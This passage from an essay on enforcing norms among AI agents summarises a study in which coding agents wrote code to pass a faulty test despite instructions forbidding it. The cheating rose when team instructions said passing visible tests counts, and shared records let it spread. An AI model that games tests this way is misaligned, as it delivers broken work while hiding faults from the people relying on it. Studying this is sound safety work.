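Telling agents a norm does not guarantee that they will follow it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway.

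Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of what each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, although the record was still empty, so they had nobody to copy. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated.

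The rule against cheating had not changed, but the agents now knew what the system would accept. A city could make the same mistake with the garbage norms if it required robots to clean but told their operators that every on-time delivery counts as a success.

From the second round on, the record also showed the agents which of their teammates' submissions the system had accepted. Such a record could help cheating spread, because by Bayes' rule an unpunished violation is evidence that a norm is not in force. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that cleaning is obligatory and has the same expectations as the newcomer to the civility game. After seeing two hurried agents kick garbage aside, it would be only 31% sure.

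A regulator therefore has a reason to catch the first violations early, before other agents see that nothing happened to the offenders.
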